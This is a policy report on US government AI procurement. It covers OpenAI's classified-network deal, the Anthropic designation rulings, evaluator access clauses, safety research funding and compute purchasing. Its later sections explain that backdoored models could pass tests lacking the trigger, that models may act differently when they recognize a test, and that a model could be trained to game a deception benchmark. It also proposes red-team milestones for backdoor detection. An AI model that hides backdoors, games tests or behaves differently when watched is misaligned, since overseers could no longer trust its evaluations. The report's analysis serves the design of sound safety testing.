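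### OpenAI's classified-network agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement on February 27, OpenAI said it had reached a deal to put its models on classified networks. It did not say what kind of contract this was, but documents that The Intercept later obtained showed that it was an amendment to the 2025 prototype OTA.

The two sides negotiated the deal in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it rushed. Having an OTA in place probably helped, as it had with Janssen's deal in 2020, and the companies and officials had been discussing an expansion since at least early February. Wider use of the models could have counted as follow-on production. By amending the prototype agreement instead, the department could expand their use without first deciding whether the prototype had succeeded.

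The agreement allows "any lawful use" and refers to existing laws and department policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After protests from users and from employees of OpenAI and Google, Altman announced changes on March 2. The new wording bars intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws." OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

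Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, points out two weaknesses in the agreement. Its limits depend largely on how the government itself interprets the laws the agreement refers to. The word "intentionally" could also exclude from those limits information about Americans that the system produces while doing something else. For example, an analyst might ask for a foreign suspect's contacts and receive detailed profiles of several Americans.

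OpenAI says its main protection is technical. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company controls access and can update the filters that check for prohibited uses. Unlike a contract, these controls could stop a prohibited use before it happens. But the disclosed terms do not cover what happens if a filter blocks a use the government considers lawful. The February 27 amendment's "System Oversight" section might cover this, but the government redacted all of it. The same amendment lets the department place OpenAI engineers with military commands.

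Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks, and the department signed with more companies in May. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved away from Anthropic by September 10. He said the department's mistake had been to rely on a single model. The 2025 OTAs could have prevented that reliance, since they gave the department four suppliers for $8 million. But of the four, only Anthropic had a model on classified networks before the dispute, so the others were not ready to replace it.

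### Two designations and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, on defense purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
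| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Also includes "manipulating" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The department had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The evidence showed that the company could not see, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Government lawyers later argued instead that an update might be corrupted. Lin noted that the department tests each new version before using it, and that its records did not explain why those tests would miss a corrupted one.

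The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to updates. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the opinion, quotes the majority as saying that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The department will always need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. The judges found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. In dissent, Judge Henderson wrote that the law was meant for deceptive acts and did not apply to a company that openly enforced its own terms.

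The rulings do not formally conflict, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more to the department in practice because it allows Claude's exclusion to continue. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request.

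It is unclear whether Anthropic's OTA is still in effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the department canceled its contracts with the company. But the government argued in California that agencies had not yet terminated any, and Judge Lin replied that this was only because her earlier order had blocked the ban.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes the freedom to negotiate an OTA's terms less valuable to a company. Pfizer could credibly refuse the usual terms in 2020, but an AI company that refuses a term today may risk losing all its defense business. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice.

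### Should contracts set AI policy?

Tillipman argues that the government is settling questions of surveillance and autonomous weapons through individual deals, which are badly suited to the job. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without a public debate. The public learned of OpenAI's surveillance terms from Altman's posts on social media.

Limits on how the government uses a model are also hard to enforce. Under an ordinary contract, a company that objects to a use of its product must usually keep working and seek money later. Under an OTA, it has only the remedies it negotiated. It could withdraw the model, but the disputed use would already have happened, and withdrawal may not even be possible. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

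The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic said it had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

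This argument is strong against any limit that is vague or depends on a phone call during an operation. It is weaker against a written ban, since officials know about it in advance and can plan to use another model for that task. It also relies on existing law already setting the right limits. Amodei argued that the law may not do so for surveillance, because AI can easily combine records that nobody previously had time to search.

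But a company's restrictions are not a good substitute for law either. Anthropic's executives answer to its owners and could drop the two limits at any time. Even if they keep them, the department can buy from a competitor. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer these questions. Until they do, a contract may be the only document that sets specific limits, which is a good reason to publish its terms.

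### Ordinary purchases and unpaid testing

An agency that just wants to use a commercial model can buy access through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide deals for ordinary goods and services. The agency needs neither a prototype project nor other transaction authority. In August 2025, GSA announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI made a similar offer.

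The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The government does not pay for this access.

| | Prototype OTA | GSA purchase | CAISI agreement |
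|---|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | Models, custom prototypes and the company's engineers | The commercial product | Access for testing |
| Price | Negotiated, up to a ceiling | Set by a government-wide deal | None |
| Limits on use | Negotiable in law, but department policy requires "any lawful use" | GSA has proposed a similar rule | Testing only |
| Main weakness | Hard to judge whether the work succeeded | No special right to study the model | The company can decline to take part |

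GSA would be the natural first choice for office work such as drafting and summarizing. An OTA makes more sense when the product needs substantial changes or the agency does not yet know what it needs. CAISI's agreements cost the least and come closest to what a safety evaluator wants, but the government is not paying under them, so it has no money to withhold if a company gives access late or not at all.

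Buying through GSA may not avoid the dispute over permitted uses. Tillipman reported in March 2026 that GSA had drafted a clause for civilian contracts requiring AI companies to allow any lawful government use. The clause would also bar AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's policies. If GSA adopted the clause broadly, a company might have to remove safeguards even for an agency that had not asked it to.

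### What an evaluator's access clause must specify

A contract to use a model does not automatically include the right to study it. An agency that wants its own staff or an outside group to look for dangerous abilities or hidden faults should write that right into the agreement, however it buys access. The clause should cover five points.

- **The models.** Naming the product is not enough, because one name can cover several versions with different safeguards. The CDC's trouble with refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, so tests of Claude Gov might not have revealed it. The clause should list each version the government uses and cover their replacements automatically. If evaluators need to see models that the company uses internally but has not released, it should include those too.

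- **The timing.** The clause should give evaluators a fixed period before each new version goes into use, such as 30 days. "Reasonable" notice could shrink to almost nothing in a hurry, and OpenAI's classified agreement took only a few days to negotiate. The clause also needs a consequence for late access, such as delaying deployment or holding back a payment.

- **The depth of access.** At the most basic level, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. With more access, they can test the model with its safeguards switched off, retrain it to see what abilities emerge, or examine its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The right level depends on the risk. The department tested Claude by comparing its responses with expected ones, but Michael feared hidden backdoors. A model with a backdoor could pass thousands of such tests if none of them included the trigger. Deeper access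 also calls for stricter security, since stolen weights would let someone else run the model.

- **Publication.** Evaluators should be able to publish their findings after giving the company a short, fixed time to identify trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The company should not have a veto. For classified findings, the clause should name the officials and congressional committees that will receive them. Relying on public records requests would be a mistake, since The Intercept had to sue for the 2025 agreements and still received many pages with the important parts blacked out.

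- **Withdrawal.** Either side may want to leave, so the clause should let evaluators keep their data, finish tests already under way and report that access has ended. It should also cover a ban imposed by the government itself. On February 27, 2026, GSA told agencies that its AI platform would immediately suspend all of Anthropic's models, which would have cut off any evaluation running there. The Defense Department, meanwhile, gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Evaluators should keep their access for as long as any part of the government is still using the model.

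## Funding AI safety research

An agency can fund AI safety research within weeks if the amount is small or a suitable agreement already exists. The main federal programs of 2026 moved more slowly, even when they used OTAs. DARPA planned to sign awards for high-assurance AI about four months after asking for proposals. The National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to give independent research teams their main funding 16 months after announcing the program.

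Safety research also varies much more than vaccines did. It can include both a tamper-resistant chip and a mathematical proof about how AI systems learn, and an official would need different kinds of legal agreement to pay for them.

### Which safety work is a prototype

| Kind of work | Example | Prototype? | Best way to fund it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tools | Software that tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon | Yes, if officials will try it out | Prototype OTA |
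| Interpretability methods, which show how a model reaches its answers | A detector for hidden backdoors | A working detector is; a general theory probably isn't | Prototype OTA or prize for a tool, grant for theory |
| Secure software and hardware | Server enclosures that resist tampering | Yes | Prototype OTA, perhaps with a promise to buy |
| Basic alignment research, on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend | A proof about when training produces deceptive behavior | Not on an ordinary reading | Grant or research OTA |

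Most tools fit the statute's broad list of prototypes, but the Defense Department must also connect the project to its own mission. That connection is easy to make for software that checks the models its staff use, but harder for a theory about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

In practice, DARPA uses "prototype" more broadly than the table does. Its CLARA program combines machine learning with automated reasoning, which follows explicit logical rules, so that people can check how a system reached its conclusions. Grosof (2026) told potential applicants in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* that the program aimed to create new foundations, and labeled the work "6.1," the department's budget code for basic research. Yet DARPA said every award would be a prototype OTA, according to *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* in Intelligence Community News.

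The program's structure partly justifies calling the work a prototype project. Teams begin with a feasibility study, and the second phase is a proof of concept, which the statute includes in its definition. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* adds that part of the work is building software libraries. But a team that stops after the 15-month feasibility study may have built nothing that an engineer would call a prototype. DARPA has stretched the word to cover basic research, much as the Army stretched it to cover mass production.

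The research OTA statute requires recipients to match the government's money where practicable, which few universities could do. Officials can usually avoid that requirement by using a prototype OTA, which gives them a reason to fund AI safety research that way.

An official who is unsure which authority to use can leave the choice open. DARPA's Multi X Office, for example, has invited research ideas under all three of its authorities, which cover research OTAs, prototype OTAs and experimental purchases, and can then choose the one that suits each proposal.

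Basic alignment research usually needs none of these. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, recommends NSF's existing fast grants, EAGER and RAPID, which require no new law. More than 10% of the projects in an earlier NSF program of this kind were linked to transformative results. A prize is better when the agency can describe a solution but doesn't know who might find it.

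### DARPA's two programs

CLARA shows how long a fairly quick OTA competition takes. DARPA issued the call on February 10, 2026, and asked for one-page abstracts by March 2 and proposals by April 10. Granted's *DARPA Launches CLARA Program for High-Assurance AI Systems* (2026), a notice on a grant-finding site, gives June 9 as the target for signing awards. That is 119 days after the call, about twice the median for the vaccine OTAs. Applicants had about half of that time to write their proposals. DARPA (2026) kept the awards small, limiting each to $2 million over two years.

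AI Forge is the closest thing the federal government has to a dedicated AI safety research program. The White House's AI Action Plan called for it in July 2025, and DARPA and NSF developed it with CAISI, the government's AI testing center. DARPA (2026) says it will complement companies' own research with foundational work on national security problems. It started with three subjects, which NSF defined when the program's first report came out:

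- interpretability, which makes AI systems' behavior and decisions understandable to people
- AI control, which provides evidence that a model stays within set limits and prepares ways to keep human control over more capable ones
- adversarial robustness, which keeps a system working properly under deliberate attack

Eight leading AI companies and more than 15 government AI chiefs chose the first research problems for DARPA's AI Forge program at a workshop in January 2026. In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities to describe their abilities and interests, and nearly 130 replied, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*.

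In the AI Forge program, a nonprofit called Riverside Research does a job much like ATI's. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the program's website, Riverside sends the call to universities and passes their five-page outlines to a governing council. The council invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and chooses the winners. Riverside then negotiates a subcontract with each winner for 12 months of work. In the first cycle, each project could cost up to $1.5 million, not counting computing, and the program expects a new call about every six months.

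To find out in advance what would slow the awards, DARPA also asked each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract containing federal clauses within 30 days of selection and, if not, which clauses had caused the delay. A flexible agreement between DARPA and Riverside saves little time if a university's lawyers then need three months to review the subcontract.

Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license that lets any company use them, which is nearly the opposite of Pfizer's licensing terms. Open release suits safety research because a method for detecting dangerous behavior does the most good if every developer adopts it. It also lets attackers study the method, so the program will have to test whether its tools still work against an opponent who has read the code.

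The entry rules are narrower than the subject requires. Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, and each may submit only one outline per cycle, so a university with several strong safety groups must choose among them. Independent nonprofits, which do much AI safety research, can take part only as a university's partner or subcontractor. National laboratories can't take part at all. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, which excludes some people already working in American labs.

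In August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. By late October, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed a second set of problems and a fourth subject, AI assurance. The new questions include how to control AI systems that do research on their own and how to check scientific results that exceed human expertise. Both matter more as AI does more of the research. The program's six-month cycle lets it add such questions fairly quickly, but a 12-month project whose leader may spend only 20% of their time on it may not be able to answer them.

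### NSF's plan for independent teams

NSF uses OTAs to fund whole research organizations. It previewed the idea in December 2025 as "Tech Labs" and launched it in May 2026 as X-Labs, announcing up to $1.5 billion over ten years. AIP, which covers science policy, reports that the awards are exempt from the rules that govern NSF's other awards because they are OTAs.

NSF (2026) set out the schedule for one of the first topics, quantum systems. Written proposals were due by July 24, and invited teams would present live to a review panel around the start of September. In December, the winners were due to begin a nine-month planning phase worth up to $1.5 million each. The main phase, at $10 million to $50 million a year, would begin in September 2027 for the teams that passed another review.

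NSF originally planned to choose one or two teams for each of five topics in the main phase, or five to ten teams in total. If the money were spread evenly over the decade, each team would receive $15 million to $30 million a year, far more than a CLARA or AI Forge award.

The structure would suit an independent safety laboratory well. NSF's call for proposals requires each team to control its own budget, hiring, research direction and inventions by the main phase, and to make decisions in "days not weeks." Senior staff must work full time. Teams propose their own milestones, each with a payment and a test of completion, and can ask to renegotiate them if the technology changes.

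But none of the five topics for 2026 is AI safety. In September, NSF completed the list with AI for physical systems, a biology topic called "From Sequence to Function," and computation at the limits of physics. The rules also exclude technologies that already attract substantial private investment, and projects that mainly build testbeds or data centers. A safety team would have to argue that private investment in AI isn't funding work on its problem. That argument is reasonable for basic alignment research but weaker for security products that companies already sell. NSF could remove most of the doubt about eligibility by naming AI safety as a topic in 2027.

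### Two comparisons, at NIST and in Britain

NIST launched its AI safety consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits. Unlike members of the kind of consortium the Army used, they signed cooperative research agreements, under which a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and facilities with partners but cannot pay them. The group can help develop testing methods, but NIST would need a separate grant, contract or OTA to fund a team.

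Britain has used ordinary grants to fund AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million and free cloud computing. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries.

The British program took about seven months from launch to first awards, longer than DARPA planned for CLARA, so a simple grant is not necessarily fast. But the British program could fund theoretical work in fields such as mathematics and economics without having to describe a proof as a prototype. It also accepted researchers from abroad, whom AI Forge mostly excludes.

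### What a "Warp Speed for AI" would buy

Proposals for a large government AI project differ more in their aims than in their slogans. In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation proposed a multibillion-dollar project. It would buy secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks, test facilities for outside researchers, and a computing platform for government models. The leading AI companies would have to share their plans and cooperate on safety.

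Hammond wanted the government to train models more powerful than companies could profitably build, so that researchers could study the dangers early. He accepted that this might create a dangerous system. The plan depended on the government getting ahead of the companies, and a few billion dollars would no longer be enough for that. An OTA could pay for the data centers and research, but both sides must agree, so compulsory cooperation would require a law.

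Two years later, in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposed a government program mainly to reach automated AI research sooner, with a system that could fit ten years of progress into one. The government would define the goal, create tests, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect companies from spies. This goal is clearer than "safe AI," but reaching it faster could leave safety researchers less time. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to pursue it, whereas D'Souza and colleagues recommend the Warp Speed model for problems that markets neglect.

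*Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), a plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP), is closer to the vaccine program's methods. It proposes an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to understand how AI models work, paid for with prizes and advance purchase commitments. Defense and intelligence agencies would describe the tools they want. The plan also suggests a secure government computing cluster where researchers could test defenses, and prizes for chips that resist physical attack. It proposed "X-Labs" as well, and NSF later adopted the name and annual funding range. But NSF chose to pay by milestone, while IFP wanted long-term block grants with few conditions.

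Kraprayoon proposes that DARPA and NSF lead a consortium under an OTA to fund research and secure companies' cooperation. Companies would supply computing and access to their models, and would keep full commercial rights to the results. AI Forge has since adopted parts of this idea, but it uses open licenses instead of shared rights among members.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes spending mainly on government staff and facilities. It calls for a larger CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff, able to test dangerous models and warn the president in an emergency. This would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and another $67 million to $155 million a year to run. CAISI had $10 million a year in mid-2025. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

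Of these plans, expanding CAISI would do the most to make the others work, because prizes and purchase commitments need someone to judge whether results are real. Operation Warp Speed could rely on the FDA to do this for vaccines.

### Could the government promise to buy a safety result?

IFP gives two reasons for trying a purchase commitment. Researchers disagree about which interpretability methods will work, and a commitment lets the government reward whichever succeeds without choosing in advance. The government also pays nothing unless someone meets its goal.

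The first reason is persuasive. The second understates the risk, because the government could also pay for a tool that passes its test but fails in use. Officials might then trust a dangerous model because a certified tool had rated it safe, which would leave them less safe than having no tool.

A vaccine trial measures whether vaccinated people get sick, which is much of what matters, but an AI safety test usually measures a substitute for safe behavior. Suppose the government promised to pay for any method that cut a model's deceptive answers on a known set of questions by 90%. A company could train its model on similar questions and collect the payment, even if the model still deceived people in situations the test didn't cover. Keeping the questions secret would help, but the model might still behave differently when it recognized a test. A method that works on this year's models may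 also fail on next year's.

CAISI would be the obvious certifier, but it lacks the FDA's power to keep a product off the market. It also helped develop AI Forge, so it might judge projects it had helped shape. A panel of outside experts would be more independent, but many of the people who understand the work best are employed or funded by AI companies, and a panel that excluded them all might miss technical tricks.

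Proponents have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Milestone payments limit the loss if an approach fails. Rival teams give the government several chances at success if they use different methods, and each team has a reason to expose flaws in the others' results. Independent judges can write new tests after the teams have finished their tools. These measures don't help when nobody can describe the desired result, as is usually the case in basic alignment research.

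Kraprayoon limits purchase commitments to areas with clear technical milestones and gives secure computing clusters as an example. That limit seems right, because testers can try to break into a cluster, but nobody can yet specify a test that would show a highly capable AI system has safe goals.

A commitment also helps only if researchers lack money. Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's questionnaire, which shows plenty of interest, but answering takes little effort and doesn't prove that each has a team ready to start. Kraprayoon thinks people are scarce enough to justify a fellowship program costing about $40 million a year. Hammond argued in 2023 that few researchers had unrestricted access to large models or the computing power to study them.

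What is in short supply probably differs by field. Secure hardware needs money for equipment and manufacturing, and companies with trained engineers could respond to a large order. For interpretability and alignment, a sudden prize might mostly raise the salaries of the same few hundred specialists. A commitment lasting several years would do more, because it would give students and engineers in nearby fields time to switch. Like Moderna, small teams would also need money before they produced results. Otherwise the winners would probably be large AI companies, which can fund their own work but would be building tools to judge their own products.

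The Defense Department's most recent experiment with paying by outcome avoids several of these problems by paying for savings, which are easy to count. *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026) describes an OTA worth up to $100 million in its first year, which CDAO signed with the investment firm Red Cell Partners and announced on September 8. Red Cell pays all the upfront costs. The companies it backs use AI to cut the department's spending and receive a share of the savings they can prove. For example, an AI auditing tool might let the Air Force cancel a consulting contract.

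Even savings can be disputed. The Air Force might have canceled the contract anyway, or might have to hire someone else a year later to do the same work. Both sides therefore need to agree in advance on what would have happened without the tool. This is harder for safety research, because an accident that never happens has no recorded cost to compare. Negotiating the agreement also took time, and Red Cell said its founder had worked on it for about two years.

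### A $100 million program with four milestones

A safety program could pay for results if it chose a narrow enough problem. One candidate is detecting backdoors, where someone has trained a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Defense officials feared such tampering in their dispute with Anthropic. Judges can also plant backdoors themselves, so they would know the right answers. The following design is an illustration, and an agency would need technical advice on the exact numbers.

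The agency would sign prototype OTAs with eight teams that together use at least three methods. It would spend $90 million on milestone payments and $10 million on judges and test models.

| Milestone | Payment | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Working tool, month 3 | $2 million each to 8 teams ($16 million) | Judges run the tool themselves and reproduce the team's results on a public set of models |
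| 2. Hidden test, month 9 | $4 million each to the best 6 that pass ($24 million) | On 40 new models, half with backdoors, the tool catches at least 15 of 20 and wrongly flags no more than 2 |
| 3. Attack by experts, month 18 | $10 million each to the best 3 that pass ($30 million) | Hired attackers read the tool's code, then build 50 models to fool it; it catches at least 45 and wrongly flags no more than 2 of 200 clean models |
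| 4. Use by officials, month 30 | $10 million each to the best 2 that pass ($20 million) | Agency staff run the tool without help on altered copies of models they plan to use, and it catches at least 45 of 50 backdoors and wrongly flags no more than 1 of 100 clean copies |

The second milestone is hard to pass by luck. A tool that flipped a coin for each model would succeed about once in 240,000 attempts. But a tool that only just passed would still be unreliable in practice, because real backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 models have one. The tool would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag 990 clean models, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. At the third milestone's standard, it would catch 90 and wrongly flag 99, and nearly half of its alarms would be real. The later payments are larger mainly because that improvement makes the tool useful.

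Teams would receive half of the first payment on signing, so that a university group or small nonprofit could hire people. If no team passed the second milestone, the agency would have spent at most $26 million, including the cost of the judges, and could spend the rest on something else. Each team's agreement would also be worth at most $26 million, well below the amount that requires a senior official's approval under the statute. Holding a competition at the start would preserve the agency's option to award follow-on production without another competition.

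The judges would receive a fixed fee whatever the results, and could have no financial ties to the teams or to the companies whose models they used. The attackers would earn a bonus for each backdoor that escaped detection, because otherwise they might not try hard. Teams could change their research plans as they learned more, but nobody could relax the pass marks after seeing a result. Novavax's agreement changed at least 21 times, and passing a safety test that officials could adjust that often would be little evidence of safety.

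The program would also need the right to examine and alter the weights of real models, at least for the last milestone. The agency should settle this with the developers before signing with the teams. If a developer refused, the judges could use models with publicly available weights, but the results would be weaker evidence about the systems officials use.

The hardest weakness to fix is that a foreign intelligence service might hide a backdoor more skillfully than the hired attackers could. Passing all four milestones would show that the tool catches the kinds of backdoors that experts knew how to build at the time. The agency could set aside part of its budget each year to test the tool against new attacks, and stop relying on it if it began to miss them.

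Officials could build the hidden test models while teams wrote proposals. On CLARA's schedule, they would sign agreements about four months after the call for proposals and see the first working tools three months later. To start within weeks, they would need a base agreement already in place with the likely teams. AI Forge's network of universities could be a start on one if DARPA also let independent nonprofits lead projects.

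## Securing computing power

An agency that tests AI models or funds safety research also needs computing power. It can rent time on chips that are already running, reserve chips that a company has not yet installed, or pay for a new facility. Of these, an OTA best suits a new facility, but only if the design includes something nobody has built before.

| What the agency wants | Best route | Main weakness |
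|---|---|---|
| Time on existing chips | Cloud procurement contract | Prices change quickly, and large clusters may be full |
| Computing time for researchers | National laboratory, or the National AI Research Resource | Researchers compete for a limited supply |
| Reserved future capacity | Procurement contract with a delivery date and options | The supplier may deliver late |
| A cluster that foreign spies can't break into | Prototype OTA | Design and construction take far longer than signing |
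| A very large data center | Lease of federal land to a company | A lease alone gives the agency no computing |

### Why rented chips are rarely a prototype

A cloud company that rents an agency the same servers it rents to banks isn't demonstrating anything new. An unusual military use of a model might count as a prototype, but the new part would be the model or its software, and the chips would be ordinary supplies.

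A genuine prototype project can still include computing among its costs. A notice from the Department of War describes an OTA with a nonprofit partner to speed up prototypes of medical countermeasures, partly by connecting companies with national high-performance computing. A safety research project could include computing in the same way. The case for treating the award as a prototype project weakens as computing takes up more of the budget. If $90 million of a $100 million award paid for chips, the agency would mostly be buying cloud services.

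Rivals would also have a reason to object. Oracle successfully challenged a 2018 award to REAN Cloud that grew out of a prototype for moving military software to the cloud. Officials can instead order quickly, without negotiating a new contract, under the cloud contracts that the Defense Department signed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. Those contracts are worth up to $9 billion in total.

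An OTA does help with advance payment. In its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the market, bases chip rental prices on the assumption that customers pay 25% in advance for terms of three months or more. Under ordinary contracts for commercial services, the government can generally pay no more than 15% before work starts, while the Defense Department's OTAs are exempt from the general ban on advance payments. But a supplier might not insist on a deposit from the US government, and an official can't call a purchase a prototype just to pay one.

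### A data center built to resist spies

The case for an OTA is much stronger when the agency needs security that the market doesn't offer. RAND, a research organization, rates the protection of AI models on a five-level scale. At level 4, a data center can withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers. IFP wrote in 2025 that no AI training data center had reached that level, and proposed that the Defense Department build and run a pilot cluster that would meet it.

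Existing classified data centers restrict access well but were not designed for thousands of closely linked AI chips. Commercial AI data centers can run that many chips but lack adequate security. IFP argues that companies underinvest in security because any company that spent enough to stop a determined state would fall behind its competitors. A secure cluster would therefore be a proof of concept in the ordinary sense, and the government would have a reason to pay for it.

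FAS wants level 5 security for its proposed expansion of CAISI, in a facility with no connection to outside networks. The most thorough tests require a copy of the model's weights, which spies might try to steal. The facility could be small, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. FAS cites an estimate of 128 to 512 chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. Less sensitive tests could run at Energy Department laboratories.

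CAISI's parent agency has other transaction authority only for semiconductor programs, so the Defense or Energy Department might have to sign the agreement. The prototype could consist of the servers, their tamper-resistant enclosures and the monitoring system, installed in an existing building. That would avoid most of the limits on using prototype OTAs for construction.

The agreement should also define success. For example, the agency could place dummy model weights in the cluster and give hired attackers six months to copy them, including by posing as maintenance staff. A cluster that passed could still fail against a state with more time and money, but the test would be much stricter than checking that the supplier had installed the right equipment.

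Signing an agreement quickly would save only a small part of the time needed to get a facility running. In FAS's plan, officials start the security research and purchasing in the first six months and begin construction 12 to 18 months in. If an OTA cut the negotiations from nine months to two, the agency would still wait well over a year for a working facility.

### Reserved capacity

Operation Warp Speed reserved factory space before anyone knew which vaccines would need it. In June 2020 BARDA placed an order worth about $628 million with Emergent BioSolutions under a contract from 2012, mostly to hold production capacity through 2021. In March 2021 the company found that contamination had ruined enough material for up to 15 million doses of Janssen's vaccine. Production stopped for months, and the government did not get the doses on time despite having reserved the space early.

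A government buying AI chips faces a similar risk but has less influence over its suppliers. In 2020 the US government was the most important customer a vaccine maker could have. In AI, it competes for computing power with companies that spend far more. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, according to Harmon (2026).

For most of 2026, those companies left little computing power for anyone else. They reserved almost all new chips under contracts of up to five years, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on SemiAnalysis' data. SemiAnalysis listed Nvidia's H100 chip as sold out to on-demand customers from February to April. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some businesses paid more than the going rate to secure future access.

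An agency can't easily match a five-year commitment, because it can't promise money that Congress has not yet provided. It can commit to one year, with options for more. A supplier that needs to borrow for construction will usually prefer a customer who commits to all five years.

The market eased in November. Contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10%, the first monthly drop on record for most contract lengths, and buyers could reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s from February 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. As 华尔街见闻 explains, the new supply has three main sources:

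- Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts of computing online, mostly for leases of one to three years.
- SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity for short-term rental.
- New US export rules have left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to overseas customers, without a tenant.

A leading chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them need about 20 megawatts. The capacity released by the export rules could supply 15 times that amount. In December 2026, an agency with money could probably reserve 10,000 chips for early 2027 under an ordinary contract. In the spring, it could not have counted on doing so under any form of agreement.

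A supplier can honor a reservation only if it has a finished building, a working network and enough electricity. The consulting firm 451 Research estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data center capacity by the end of 2030 (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). Signing a contract in 27 days does not help if the power company connects the site six months late.

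SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has been looking for outside computing to run the company's Grok model, and said he would consider only GB300 chips that were already switched on. An agency that can't find enough running chips can protect itself by starting payment only when the cluster passes a test at full load, charging the supplier a set amount for each week of delay, and keeping the right to leave after 90 days. It can also split the order between two sites on different power grids. A procurement contract can include all of these terms.

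### What 10,000 chips would cost

Ten thousand chips running for a year provide 87.6 million chip-hours. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis put the usual contract price of an H100 at $2.10 to $2.70 an hour. At $2.50 an hour, a year's use of all ten thousand would cost $219 million.

That is too low for a leading chip today, because Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022 and has since released two newer generations. In late November, the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and the B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a much lower median of $5.45 among posted on-demand prices for the newest group of chips, up from $2.12 in October 2024. That group includes the RTX 5090, a consumer card that costs much less to rent.

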